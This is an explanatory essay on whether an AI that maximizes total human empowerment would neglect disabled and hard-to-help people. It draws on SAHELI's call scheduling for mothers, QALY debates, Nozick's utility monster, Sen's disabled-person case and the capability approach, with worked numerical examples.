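Chitra comes last because she will probably start again without a call. Asha and Bina respond equally well to a call, but Bina shares a phone with her relatives and often loses access to it, so the effect on her soon fades. SAHELI therefore schedules Asha's call first. Bina might gain far more from a phone of her own, but the system can only schedule calls.

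This objective is almost purely additive, because a week of listening counts the same for every mother. It counts only what a call adds, so it avoids the main fault of the job training bonuses.

The first field trial lasted seven weeks and included 23,003 mothers in three groups. According to *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), any mother could already request a call by ringing the program and hanging up. One group had only this option. In the second, staff also called an average of 225 mothers a week whom the algorithm had chosen, and in the third they called mothers in rotation. Verma and colleagues report that calls to mothers chosen by the algorithm reduced the drop in listening by 32% compared with no extra calls, while calls in rotation reduced it by 5%, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the algorithm and rotation is less certain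 (p = 0.098).

A later trial compared two ways of training the neural network. The original version learned to predict mothers' behavior as accurately as possible. The new one learned to choose the calls that would lead to the most listening, even if some of its predictions were worse. Each version chose 300 mothers a week to call for six weeks, from its own group of 3,000. The new version prevented about 560 lost weeks of listening, roughly three times the original's 181. That was about 0.31 weeks per call, compared with 0.10 for the original.

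Listening is only a means to better health, but *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) notes that SAHELI had been optimizing how much mothers listened, and that its developers had been measuring the same thing. In a later trial with 34,453 mothers, interviewers who didn't know who had received a call surveyed 1,554 of them three months after their due dates. The average score for still taking calcium pills was 0.31 out of 1 among mothers who had received a call and 0.24 among similar mothers who had not. For iron pills the scores were 0.28 and 0.23, a difference that could more easily be chance. More of the called mothers could also give their baby's birth weight. The evidence for better health is weaker than the evidence for more listening, because Verma and colleagues highlight these three results from a longer survey, and only about half of the mothers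 interviewers tried to reach completed it.

There is little evidence on whether SAHELI distributes calls fairly. Verma and colleagues checked that the groups in the 9,000-mother trial were similar in background and in how much they listened at the start. This makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't show which mothers the system favored within a group. Their account of the five-year project doesn't break down calls by income, education, language or phone ownership, although the neural network uses all four. The health survey compared mothers SAHELI chose with mothers it would have chosen, so it doesn't show which mothers the system passed over.

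A useful check would compare the mothers who got calls with everyone enrolled. If women with little schooling got fewer calls, the developers would also need to know whether calls helped these women less or the network had underestimated the benefit. They could find out by giving a small share of calls at random, because the system otherwise collects little data on the women it passes over.

### QALYs and disabled patients

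Health economists have argued longest about people who gain less from the same help. They often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction, usually set by asking members of the public how bad they think a condition would be.

Suppose two patients each need a $20,000 operation to survive, and each would then live ten more years. One is otherwise healthy. The other has paraplegia, and the survey gives a year with paraplegia a weight of 0.6.

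| Patient | Years gained | Weight per year | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otherwise healthy | 10 | 1 | 10 | $2,000 |
| Has paraplegia | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | $3,333 |

An operation may cost the same and work equally well for a patient with paraplegia and a patient without it. A hospital that can afford only one such operation and wants the most QALYs per dollar still treats the patient without paraplegia. If it has many patients of each kind, it treats those with paraplegia only after everyone else, solely because of their disability.

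Disabled people don't come last for every treatment. If $20,000 of rehabilitation raised the second patient's weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for 40 years, it would add 8 QALYs, though a nondisabled person would have no use for it. The interface that steadied the controls of a person with a tremor had a similar advantage. Disabled people lose priority mainly when a treatment extends life without removing the disability.

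Empowerment has the same feature. An AI may also have to protect the options people already have. Death leaves a person with no control, or 0 bits, so saving the life of someone with 16 options preserves 4 bits, while saving someone with 4 options preserves only 2. The logarithm reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. For smaller losses it can remove the difference, because losing half of one's options removes one bit whether one started with 16 or 4.

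In *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987), the philosopher John Harris made the best-known objection to allocating treatment by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). He called it double jeopardy, because a person disabled by an injury would suffer again when the injury weakened their claim to life-saving treatment. Harris argued that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to be saved, whatever their expected quality of life.

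Peter Singer, John McKie and colleagues replied in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995). They argued that people choosing a policy without knowing which patient they would turn out to be would want scarce treatment to go where it produced the better life, since each of them could then expect a better life if rescued. This argument depends on the quality-of-life weights being right. People with long-term disabilities often rate their own lives much higher than the public rates them. If a person with paraplegia values the next ten years as much as anyone else does, a chooser who might become that person has no reason to give them lower priority.

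If the weight were changed to 1, a year with paraplegia would count as much as a year in full health, and curing paraplegia would add no QALYs. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organization that assesses the value of drugs, therefore reports the QALY alongside a second measure, which counts each added year of life equally for everyone. The second measure protects disabled patients when treatment extends life, but it ignores whether the added years are healthy.

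Around 1990, Oregon wanted to extend public health insurance to everyone below the poverty line and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. Its first draft ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and put some minor dental work above lifesaving surgery. The state revised the method and ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, of which it planned to cover 587. The new ranking still drew on a telephone survey in which residents had rated symptoms and disabilities.

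In August 1992 the federal government rejected the plan. It concluded that the survey reflected the belief that life with a disability is worth less, and that the list might therefore violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Defenders replied that the plan would insure many poor people, including disabled people, who had no coverage. Oregon removed the survey ratings, won approval in 1993 and began the program in 1994.

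A US rule of May 2024 bars organizations that receive federal health funds from denying or limiting care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The rule doesn't ban QALYs in general. Researchers can still calculate them, and organizations can still use measures that don't discount life extension in this way. The rule took effect in July 2024. Texas and 16 other states sued that September to overturn the wider regulation, objecting mainly to other parts of it. In early 2026 the suit was still pending and the provision on valuing life was in force.

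England still uses QALYs, but since 2022 it has given more weight to those gained by treating severe conditions. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should pay for new drugs, judges severity by estimating how many QALYs patients lose under existing care, compared with other people of the same age and sex.

| QALYs lost | Share of expected QALYs lost | Weight on each QALY gained |
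|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

(A condition gets the higher weight if the two tests disagree.)

Suppose a group of patients would expect 20 more QALYs without their illness but can expect only 1 with existing care. They lose 19, so a drug that adds 1 QALY counts as adding 1.7. It would then rank above an equally expensive drug that adds 1.5 QALYs for people with a mild condition. This gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, as prioritarians recommend. But the weight rises in steps, so the method also has cut-offs, and patients who lose just under 12 QALYs get no extra weight.

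NICE also applies the weight to the condition that a drug treats, so a wheelchair user who needs a drug for mild asthma gets no extra priority for using a wheelchair. The weighting helps many people with severe illnesses but does not fully answer Harris's concern that an existing disability could affect a person's treatment for another condition.

### Where an empowerment maximizer would differ

An AI that maximized total empowerment would resemble SAHELI and the QALY ranking more than the schools or job centers, because it would choose whom to help by how much its help would add. Estimating that requires knowing what would have happened without the help, and the job program measured final outcomes partly because gains were slow and expensive to estimate. An AI company that judged its system by how much control users ended up with, rather than how much they gained, would bring back the incentive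 for cream skimming.

The small effects in job training may understate the effects an AI would have. Heckman and colleagues note that it is difficult to predict how much an individual will gain, so centers could hardly have ranked applicants by expected gain even if they had wanted to. SAHELI's results suggest that software can make such predictions well enough to matter in practice, and an AI that knew its users well might do better. More accurate estimates would increase the total gain, but they would also divide people more sharply into those the AI considers worth helping and those it passes over.

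Human staff can also depart from their targets. The caseworkers in Corpus Christi used their discretion to help people with poor prospects, though staff elsewhere may have used it to turn such people away. An AI that reliably followed its objective would not depart from it in either direction, so the choice of objective would matter more than it did for a job center.

Measuring empowerment in bits can favor people who start with few options, unlike measuring weeks of listening or QALYs. But it doesn't help people whose measured gain is zero, like the bottom fifth of women in the training experiment.

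Finally, because Oregon published its ranking, officials could object to it before it affected anyone. An AI that re-ranks people every hour produces no fixed list to inspect, and the people it passes over may never learn that they were competing for help. In ARMMAN's programme, a mother whom the algorithm overlooked could at least ring and ask for a call.

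## The utility monster objection and Sen's case of the disabled person

Harris's complaint about QALYs belongs to an older family of objections to maximizing a total. If the only thing that counts is how much each person gains, someone who gains a lot from everything has a claim on everything, which leaves almost no claim for someone who gains little. Philosophers and economists have mostly argued about this in terms of happiness, but most of what they say also applies to empowerment measured in bits.

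### Nozick's argument

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pictures the utilitarian rule as a table with a row for each possible policy and a column for each individual. Each cell holds the happiness that the policy would bring that individual. A utilitarian adds up each row, giving every column equal weight, and picks the policy with the largest sum. With bits in the cells instead of happiness, this is the additive objective. Nozick's argument against the rule runs as follows:

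1. The right policy is always the one with the largest total happiness.
2. There could be a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose.
3. If such a being existed, every sacrifice to it would increase the total, so the right policy would be to sacrifice everyone else to it.
4. That policy would be unacceptable.
5. Therefore the rule in the first premise is wrong.

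Nozick calls these beings utility monsters. He introduces them while discussing how people treat animals, and then imagines people as the monsters. He considers the view that total happiness is the right standard for treating animals, even though humans have rights that no gain in total happiness can override. If people always gained more from eating an animal than the animal lost, this view would allow almost any sacrifice of animals, which Nozick thinks would make them too subordinate to us.

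### Edgeworth's unequal shares

A century earlier, the economist Francis Edgeworth had reached a similar result and welcomed it. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), he asked how to distribute wealth to produce the most happiness. He defined one person as having a greater capacity for happiness than another if they get more pleasure from the same wealth and also more extra pleasure from the same addition to it. He assumed that everyone's gains shrink as their wealth grows.

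Edgeworth first gives everyone just enough to bring them up to zero happiness, then hands out the rest in small portions. The first portions go to the people with the highest capacity for pleasure. Once their gains from further portions have shrunk enough, people with the next highest capacity start to receive some too, and so on. People of equal capacity get equal shares, but in general "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means". This is the water-filling rule, which engineers used decades later to divide a transmitter's power.

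Equal weights for everyone's happiness therefore don't imply equal shares. Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* traces the principle of equal consideration from Jeremy Bentham to the economist Arthur Pigou. John Stuart Mill attributed the slogan in the title to Bentham. Edgeworth wanted people to apply the slogan "very cautiously" until someone could measure happiness scientifically, and he suggested giving extra votes to people with more capacity for happiness.

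Edgeworth was less cautious about who those people were. He thought that capacity for pleasure rose with evolution, and that differences in capacity provided utilitarian grounds for the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. He admitted that some of his applications relied on supposed differences rather than established ones. An AI would at least estimate conversion rates from data, but its records may also reflect who has had good tools and attention from developers. Edgeworth's example shows how easily people can use a theory of efficient distribution to treat existing privilege as evidence that the privileged deserve more.

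### Sen's disabled person

Amartya Sen's best-known example involves a person who, unlike Nozick's monster, gets little utility from resources. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as another person, whom he calls a "pleasure-wizard". Utility here means happiness or the satisfaction of desires. A utilitarian dividing a fixed income between the two would give more of it to the pleasure-wizard. The disabled person would then be worse off in two ways, with fewer dollars and less utility from each one.

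Sen objects that a utilitarian would give disabled people more income only if they gained more utility from it than others, and nothing guarantees that they would, though some do. Maximizing total utility leads to equality when everyone gets the same utility from the same income. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity" because it depends on an assumption that is often false.

He had already turned the example into a formal condition, the Weak Equity Axiom. The version in Sen (1974), *Rawls versus Bentham*, concerns a fixed income to be divided among people whose gains all diminish:

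*If one person is worse off than another whenever the two have the same income, the best division must not give the first person less income than the second.*

An earlier version, in his 1973 book *On Economic Inequality*, required the first person to get strictly more.

The proof that utilitarianism violates the axiom takes only a few lines. Let W(y) be the welfare that the better-off person gets from an income of y, and let the other person get m · W(y), where m is between 0 and 1. At the highest total, an extra dollar must add as much for one as for the other:

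W′(y₁) = m · W′(y₂)

Here y₁ is the better-off person's income, y₂ is the other's, and W′ is the gain from one more dollar. Since m is less than 1, W′(y₁) must be smaller than W′(y₂). This gain shrinks as income rises, so y₁ must be larger than y₂.

By 1979 Sen had accepted that the axiom, at least in its stricter form, is stronger than the objection requires. Someone who thinks a large gain for one person can sometimes outweigh another's disadvantage still disagrees with utilitarianism if they give that disadvantage any weight of its own.

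### The same cases in bits

Measuring control instead of happiness doesn't by itself avoid the problem. Sen points out that one could add up an index of people's capabilities and maximize the total, just as utilitarians maximize total utility.

Suppose one person has fewer bits of empowerment than another whenever both have received the same amount of help. Applied to empowerment, the axiom would require the AI to give the first person at least as much help as the second. The additive objective breaks this rule in the earlier example of Persons A and B, because it gives B none of the first three hours even though B has fewer options than A after any equal amount of help.

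Whether a disability leads to this result depends on how it reduces control. Suppose it halves the number of options a person has, however much help they get. Halving the options always subtracts 1 bit, so each hour of help still adds as much as it would for anyone else, and the AI divides its time equally. An equal division satisfies the 1974 axiom but not the stricter 1973 version.

A disability that makes actions less reliable works differently. If a tremor sends 11% of attempts at a two-way switch the wrong way, each switch gives the person half a bit of control instead of one bit. This matches Sen's example almost exactly, because the person gets half as much control from any given number of switches.

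Suppose an AI has 20 hours to set up switches for this person and for someone with steady hands. For each person, the first switch takes 1 hour, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7, because the AI sets up the easiest ones first.

| Plan | Hours, steady hands | Hours, tremor | Bits, steady hands | Bits, tremor | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Equal time | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
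| Equal bits | 4 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

(With equal time, each person has three switches and an hour left over.)

The additive objective gives the person with the tremor half as many switches as the other person, each giving half as much control. To make their control equal, the AI would have to divide its time the opposite way. The example concerns an AI that can help only by providing more switches, because one that could steady the controls might put the person with the tremor first, as before.

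The empowerment version of Nozick's monster would be someone who gains so many bits from each unit of help that the AI should neglect everyone else and even take control away from them.

### Whether a cap on each goal keeps monsters out

Heitzig and Potham write that scoring each goal from 0 to 1 keeps utility monsters, whose utility has no upper limit, from dominating their measure.

Measuring goal-attainment power avoids one kind of utility monster, a being that would get extra help because its desires are so intense. Happiness has no agreed maximum, so in principle a being could care about a single meal a million times as much as anyone else does. But under goal-attainment power, a given chance of getting a meal counts the same for everybody, however badly they want it.

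But the cap applies to each goal separately, and a person can have any number of goals, so their bits can grow without limit. Heitzig and Potham assume that an individual's power can be any real number when they prove how to combine people's power.

A fixed list of goals would limit how much power one person could have. With a list of one million, nobody could have more than about 20 bits, so no gain to one person could outweigh 20 other people each losing their last choice between two options. That would protect the others, but only while the list stayed short. The measure is designed so that power from unrelated sets of choices adds up, so the list must include combinations of goals. A hundred on-off settings have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a person who controls them all has 100 bits.

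The logarithm has a similar weakness. It protects others well when a person gains options one at a time, because that person would have to multiply their options by more than a billion to outweigh 30 people each losing their last two-way choice. But each new independent switch doubles the number of combinations, so 31 switches are enough. An otherwise unremarkable wealthy person with a large building full of adjustable equipment could therefore be an empowerment monster. An AI that maximized total bits would give this person 100 new independent switches even if 99 others had to lose the only two-way choice they had.

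Under Heitzig and Potham's full objective, the AI would reject that trade because the objective gives extra weight to people with little power, not because of the cap. The cap also doesn't prevent ordinary differences in conversion rate from concentrating help. In the tremor example, every goal scores between 0 and 1, and the person with steady hands still gets four times as many hours. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their AI would usually prefer to split resources equally between two people, but they assume that both people turn resources into power at the same rate, so their conclusion doesn't cover Sen's case.

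### Are monsters too strange to matter?

Derek Parfit thought Nozick's example was misleading because people would have to imagine a life with a million times the happiness of a very well-off person, which he thought nobody could do. If we can't imagine such a life, our reaction to the example may be poor evidence of what would be right if one existed.

This criticism of the original example is fair, but it is much weaker against the version about control. We can easily imagine a person with a million independent settings to adjust, or a company manager who directs thousands of software agents. The objection also applies when people differ only slightly. If each hour spent on a person adds a fixed number of bits, someone who gains a thousandth of a bit more per hour than anyone else gets the whole budget. Sen's example involves only two people, one of whom has a common disability.

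Another reply is that diminishing returns usually favor the poor. But Edgeworth assumed diminishing returns and still gave more to people with a higher capacity. He allowed one exception, for cases where people have no guaranteed minimum and having nothing is infinitely painful. As the total supply then shrinks, as in a famine, the best division approaches equality even among people with very different capacities.

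Measured control has no such exception, because going without the AI's help never takes a person's bits to minus infinity. The additive objective therefore concentrates help most when help is scarcest. Person B got 2 hours when 7 were available, but none when only 3 were. Under this objective, an AI service that suddenly lost most of its computing power would first cut off the people who are hardest to help.

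### Whether neglected people lose anything

Nozick's monster consumes other people, whereas the AI has mostly been choosing whom to help with its own time. Someone it doesn't help is no worse off than if the AI didn't exist, so they may seem to have no grounds for complaint.

The people an AI passes over have a stronger complaint if they are paying for the help that goes to others, as they are when a government funds the AI through taxes or a company sells every customer the same subscription. Their complaint is weaker if a private donor pays.

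The additive objective also doesn't distinguish withholding help from someone from taking control away from them, because both lower that person's term in the sum. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, giving bystanders the same weight as the user would have ruled out only harms to bystanders that exceeded the user's gains.

Nozick instead proposes side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person no matter how much the total would rise. An AI could have a side constraint against reducing one person's control for another's benefit. This would stop it from sacrificing other people's control to a utility monster, but a strict version might be unworkable in a shared space, where moving a box out of one person's way often puts it in another's. Nozick also notes that such limits may not seem absolute when breaking one would save others from terrible suffering.

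A side constraint does not help Sen's disabled person, however, because nobody takes anything from the person with the tremor, who ends up with 1 bit more than before. The complaint is that their share of the help is too small. A developer who answers Nozick's objection by forbidding the AI to do harm therefore still has to answer Sen's.

### Help that people pass on

Empowered people may also help others. A nurse with better tools can care for more patients, so an AI might do more for patients by equipping the nurse than by helping them directly.

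The additive objective already accounts for this if the AI predicts it. Suppose that after an hour of the AI's help, Person A would spend 20 minutes helping Person B as effectively as the AI could. B would gain a third of an option, or about 0.12 bits, well short of the 0.32 bits that a full hour from the AI would have added. If A were a nurse who gave a full hour's worth of help to each of four people like B, helping A first would be better for everybody, because those four would gain 1.29 bits in total, as much as from an hour of group teaching by the AI, and A would still have the 1 bit from the original hour.

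So the reply holds for some people, and the AI has to find out which. It doesn't justify assuming that help for the powerful will reach everyone else. An AI that plans only a few steps ahead will miss most of the good that a nurse does with new tools, as well as the harm that someone else might do with new power.

### The case for efficiency

The most direct defense of the additive objective is that it treats everyone's interests equally, because one bit counts the same whoever has it. If an hour would add 1 bit for A and 0.32 for B, someone who gives it to B must value B's bits at least three times as highly as A's, and A may reasonably ask why.

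Sen reports two versions of this defense. The philosopher Richard Hare held that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism. The economist John Harsanyi argued that only utilitarianism avoids unfair discrimination between people whose needs are equally urgent.

Sen replies that serving people's interests equally can mean either that the last unit of help adds as much for one person as for another, or that people end up equally well off overall. If everyone were alike, the same division would achieve both. In the table of switches, the two meanings lead to opposite divisions of the 20 hours, and the AI can't choose between them from the phrase "equal weight" alone.

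One could remove the conflict by redefining the unit so that a gain for the person with the tremor counted as more. Sen calls a similar move for utility uncontroversial "mainly because it says so little". The move is even less useful here, because the formula for channel capacity fixes what a bit is, and an AI that counted one person's bits twice would no longer be maximizing the plain total.

Efficiency still matters, and it matters more when the gap between people's possible gains is larger. In the switch example, dividing the time equally loses half a bit out of 5. If an hour would instead give one person 10 bits but another only a hundredth of a bit, dividing the time equally would waste almost half the AI's effort. Sen doesn't deny this, but he objects to counting only the size of the gains. He also criticizes the opposite rule, which looks only at who is worst off, for ignoring how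 many people gain and how much.

### Control compared with happiness

In some ways the objection is weaker for control than for utility. Someone with few options isn't necessarily suffering and may live quite happily. Much of the help an AI can give, such as teaching someone to read, also takes nothing from other people except the AI's time.

But the efficiency defense is weaker for empowerment too. A utility monster is by definition as happy as the theory assumes, so a utilitarian can still argue that feeding it does enormous good. An empowerment monster may get no benefit from its hundredth on-off setting. If it doesn't, other people have given up their choices only to raise the total on a measure of empowerment.

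Control is also partly relative. Suppose two people apply for the same job, each with an even chance of getting it. Each person's power over who gets the job is about 0.32 bits, both as channel capacity and as goal-attainment power with an exponent of 2 (if staying out of the job counts as a goal that each can reach with certainty). If the AI helps one of them until that person is certain to win, the winner has 1 bit and the other has none, so their total rises from 0.64 bits to 1. An AI that maximized total happiness would have no reason to do this if both would enjoy the job equally. An AI that maximized total control would, and it would probably help whichever applicant needed less help to become certain of winning. This would make the other applicant worse off, rather than merely pass them over, because they would lose the chance they had before the AI arrived.

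People can also use control against each other. Suppose ten tenants can each open or shut their own door, which gives them 1 bit each. An AI could give their landlord a remote lock for every door, which would give the landlord 10 bits. If the landlord then kept all the doors locked, the tenants would have 0 bits and the total would be 10, as before. If the landlord locked each door only one day in ten, each tenant would still have about 0.76 bits, and the total would rise to 17.6. The additive objective would therefore rank the first outcome equal to the original arrangement and the second above it, although in both outcomes the tenants can leave home only when the landlord lets them.

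Heitzig and Potham say that they haven't investigated people's ability to influence one another's power. Their measure would count the tenants' losses if the AI correctly predicted how often the landlord would use the locks. But it would not count as a separate harm that the landlord could start using them more often at any time.

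## Conversion factors and disability in the capability approach

Sen objected that utilitarians could give a disabled person fewer resources because that person would gain less from them. His alternative, the capability approach, compares what people are able to do and be, rather than their money or happiness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines functionings as the things a person has achieved, such as travelling, being well nourished or being educated. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who is fasting may be as undernourished as someone who is starving, but only the one who is fasting has the capability to eat. Legal permission isn't enough, so a citizen who may vote but lives 200 kilometers from the polling station and has no transport lacks the capability to vote. Empowerment is closer to capability than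 to functioning, because both depend on what people could do, whether or not they do it.

### A bicycle, a wheelchair and a ramp

Conversion factors are the conditions that determine what someone can do with a resource. The usual example is a bicycle. How much it helps a person get around depends on personal factors, such as their strength and whether they learned to ride; social factors, such as whether local custom lets women cycle; and environmental factors, such as the state of the roads.

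Suppose Lena and Mara each have $2,000 and live in a town with eight places to visit. Lena buys a bicycle for $300 and can reach all eight. Mara can't walk, so a bicycle is no use to her. She buys a wheelchair for $1,500 but can enter only three of the places, because the other five have steps at the entrance.

| | Money left | Places within reach | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, with a bicycle | $1,700 | 8 | 3 |
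| Mara, with a wheelchair | $500 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Mara, with $1,200 more | $1,700 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Mara, with ramps at all five entrances | $500 | 8 | 3 |

Lena and Mara started with equal resources, but Mara is worse off because she can go to fewer places and has less money left for everything else.

A person's conversion rate is the combined effect of their conversion factors. If each woman could reach only one place without her bicycle or wheelchair, the bicycle gives Lena one bit of empowerment per $100, while the wheelchair gives Mara one bit per $950 or so. An AI that maximized total empowerment would therefore buy bicycles for people like Lena before it bought a wheelchair for Mara. Sen would draw the opposite conclusion from these figures. He would say that Mara has a claim to more than an equal share of money, because an equal share leaves her with less freedom than Lena.

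That claim has limits, because Sen offers a way to judge how well off people are but not a complete rule for dividing things among them. Also, not every disadvantage calls for a remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) gives the example of a city that spends most of its arts budget on a concert hall instead of a museum. This puts deaf residents at a disadvantage, but whether it is unjust depends partly on what a museum would have cost and what other art they can enjoy.

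### More resources or better conditions

The last two rows of the table show different remedies. Another $1,200 would give Mara as much spare money as Lena has, but Mara still couldn't get up the steps. Ramps would let her in without giving her any money.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, express the distinction in a formula that they adapted from Sen for judging AI systems:

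b = f(x; s, c)

Here b is what a person achieves, x is their resources, c is their personal characteristics, s is the condition of their society (including its roads and buildings), and f is the way they choose to use what they have. When someone makes a choice, they can vary only x and f, but c and s can change over a longer period. An AI that finds Mara a grant adds to x, one that teaches her a language changes c, and one that helps the town plan its ramps changes s. If developers let the AI only add to x, it will treat the steps as a permanent limit on Mara.

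Sometimes the choice of remedy is a moral question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* discusses Saudi Arabia at a time when women were not allowed to drive. The state could have paid for cars and chauffeurs for women, or it could have changed the rule. Sen's approach identifies the lack of mobility and its cause without prescribing either remedy. But a society that agreed everyone should be able to move around freely would have good reason to reject the rule instead of paying to work around it.

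Whether people prefer ramps to compensation or a cure often depends on where they think a disabled person's limitations come from. On the medical model, the limitations come mainly from the impairment, so there is no principled reason to prefer ramps. On the social model, they come mainly from surroundings that other people built for themselves. Few writers hold either view in its extreme form. Ramps don't relieve pain or exhaustion, and a personal aid may be the best remedy available even when society has caused the disadvantage.

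The two remedies also differ in how secure they are. The philosopher John Alexander compares a disabled woman who can travel whenever friends agree to help with one who has her own adapted vehicle. If the friends always agree, the two women can reach the same places and have the same number of bits. But the first woman depends on other people's goodwill, so Alexander would say that she is still deprived. An AI's personal assistance is like the friends' help, but the AI may also withdraw it whenever someone else's conversion rate is higher. A ramp is more secure because, once the town has built it, Mara doesn't have to compete for it every hour.

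### When many people share the cost

A ramp costs the same to build whether one person uses it or fifty do, so the cost of helping each disabled person may depend on how many others need the same thing.

Suppose an AI could build a captioning tool for a video service in 50 hours, then spend half an hour setting it up for each deaf user, who would gain 2 bits. It could instead coach hearing users, each of whom would gain 1 bit from an hour, and there are plenty of them waiting. If n deaf users share the tool,

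bits per hour = 2n / (50 + 0.5n)

| Deaf users who share the tool | Hours per user | Bits gained per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.36 |
| 34 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 3.64 |

Coaching adds more bits per hour than captions unless there are at least 34 deaf users, in which case captions add more. Helping a deaf user seems to take 25 times as many hours per bit as helping a hearing user when the deaf user is considered alone, but it takes half as many when they are one of a hundred deaf users.

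An AI that ranked people one at a time would miss this. It would count the full 50 hours against each of the 100 deaf users in turn and reject the plan every time. With 100 hours to spend, it would coach 100 hearing users and add 100 bits, although captions would have added 200. As with the clinic appointments, an AI that decided hour by hour would never start the captions. Both mistakes leave out the deaf users and also lower the total.

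To avoid the mistake, the AI has to compare projects as well as people, and count everyone a project would reach. Captions also help hearing people who are on a noisy train or still learning the language. With 20 deaf users, the captioning tool adds only 0.67 bits per hour. If 500 hearing users also gained 0.05 bits each, without any individual setup, the figure would rise to 1.08 and captions would come first. The AI should also count people who join the service later.

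Spreading the effort of building the tool across many users doesn't help people whose needs are rare. If only three people needed the tool, it would add about 0.12 bits per hour, and an AI that maximized the total would be right, by its own standard, never to build it. For Sen, those three people are as badly off as they would be if there were thousands of them. The high effort per person may still be a reason not to help them, but it doesn't show that they need help less.

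The world can never be fully adapted to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's needs vary too much for one design to suit everyone, that they sometimes conflict, and that each additional version costs more, though less than people often assume. It adds that an employer who buys a communication system that blind or deaf staff can't use may do nothing unjust if no accessible one exists, but that the failure to develop an accessible one might be unjust. An AI that considers only existing tools when listing possible projects would treat the lack of an accessible tool as a fixed obstacle to helping disabled people.

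### Earning less and paying more

Mitra, in *The Capability Approach and Disability*, uses Sen's ideas to define disability. She distinguishes potential disability, which is a loss of capability, from actual disability, which is a loss of functioning. If steps at a cinema take away Mara's opportunity to go, she has a potential disability even if she dislikes films. If she wants to go and can't, the disability is actual. Mitra attributes disability to the combination of a person's characteristics, resources and environment, so two people with the same impairment may be disabled to very different degrees. An AI that looked up an average conversion rate for each medical diagnosis would miss these differences.

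In 2004, Sen separated two economic effects of disability. The earning handicap is the income that a disabled person loses, for example because employers won't hire them. The conversion handicap is the extra money they need to live as well as a person without a disability. Ruger and Mitra (2015), in *Health, Disability and the Capability Approach*, cite the economist Wiebke Kuklys's 2005 work as an example of research analyzing disabled people's economic well-being in these terms.

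Economists estimate the conversion handicap by comparing households with the same standard of living. Mahal, Karan and colleagues (2024), in *The Earnings and Conversion Gaps for Persons with Disabilities*, used two Indian surveys of more than 85,000 households in total. They scored each household's standard of living from its possessions, such as a fan or a motorcycle, and from features of its home, such as the floor and water supply. The conversion gap is the extra amount that households with a disabled member have to spend to reach the same score as other households. They found both an earnings gap and a conversion gap, which together considerably exceeded what the government contributed to disabled people's well-being.

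Mahal and colleagues also collect earlier estimates from other countries:

| Country | Extra cost of living for households with a disabled member |
|---|---|
| Vietnam and Bosnia | 9–14% |
| China | 8–43% |
| Cambodia | 19% |
| Ghana | 26% |

The costs tended to be higher in cities and for households with two or more disabled members. The earning handicap can also be large. In a study of 15 low- and middle-income countries, employment rates were 11 to 53 percentage points lower for disabled people.

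The estimates of extra costs are probably too low as measures of need. They depend on what households buy, so a family that needs a wheelchair but can't afford one may seem to have no extra costs. Mahal and colleagues also leave out the work that relatives give up to provide care. And a household's possessions may not benefit its disabled member, who may never leave the house even if the household owns a fan and a motorcycle.

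This kind of conversion gap doesn't always put disabled people last in an AI's ranking. Suppose each person's options are proportional to what their money buys, and an AI that adds up empowerment in bits has $100 to give to one of five people.

| Recipient | What their income buys now | Bits added by $100 of help |
|---|---|---|
| Not disabled, income of $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.14 |
| Disabled, income of $700, no extra costs | $700 | 0.19 |
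| Disabled, income of $1,000, pays 19% more for everything | $840 | 0.14 |
| Disabled, income of $1,000, must first spend $160 on care | $840 | 0.16 |
| Disabled, income of $1,000, no extra costs, can use only half of the help | $1,000 | 0.07 |

An earning handicap moves a disabled person up the ranking, because they start with less money and convert new money as well as anyone. A fixed expense such as care does the same, since it uses up part of their income but none of the gift. Higher prices for everything leave their position unchanged. Of these cases, a disabled person falls behind only when the help itself is inaccessible to them.

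The third and fourth people would look alike in a survey, since disability adds 19% to the cost of living for both. Sen would say both have a claim to more than the nondisabled person. An AI that added up bits would also favor the fourth person over the nondisabled person, but it would be indifferent between the third person and the nondisabled person. Developers therefore can't use figures like those for Cambodia or Ghana to predict whether an AI would neglect disabled people.

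### What an AI measure keeps and drops

Heitzig and Potham say the capability approach inspired their measure of power, which retains much of that approach. Goal-attainment power depends on what people could do. It also includes conversion factors without requiring a list of them, because the AI estimates each person's chance of reaching each goal given their abilities, their surroundings and how other people behave. Stairs, a driving ban and an employer's prejudice would lower someone's score if the AI's model included them.

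Goal-attainment power also avoids a problem that Sen found in measures of happiness. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may stop wanting what they can't get, and then report that they are satisfied. Sen calls these changed wants adaptive preferences. If Mara had given up any wish to enter the five buildings, a survey of her happiness might show no loss, but her goal-attainment power would still be lower because she can't enter them.

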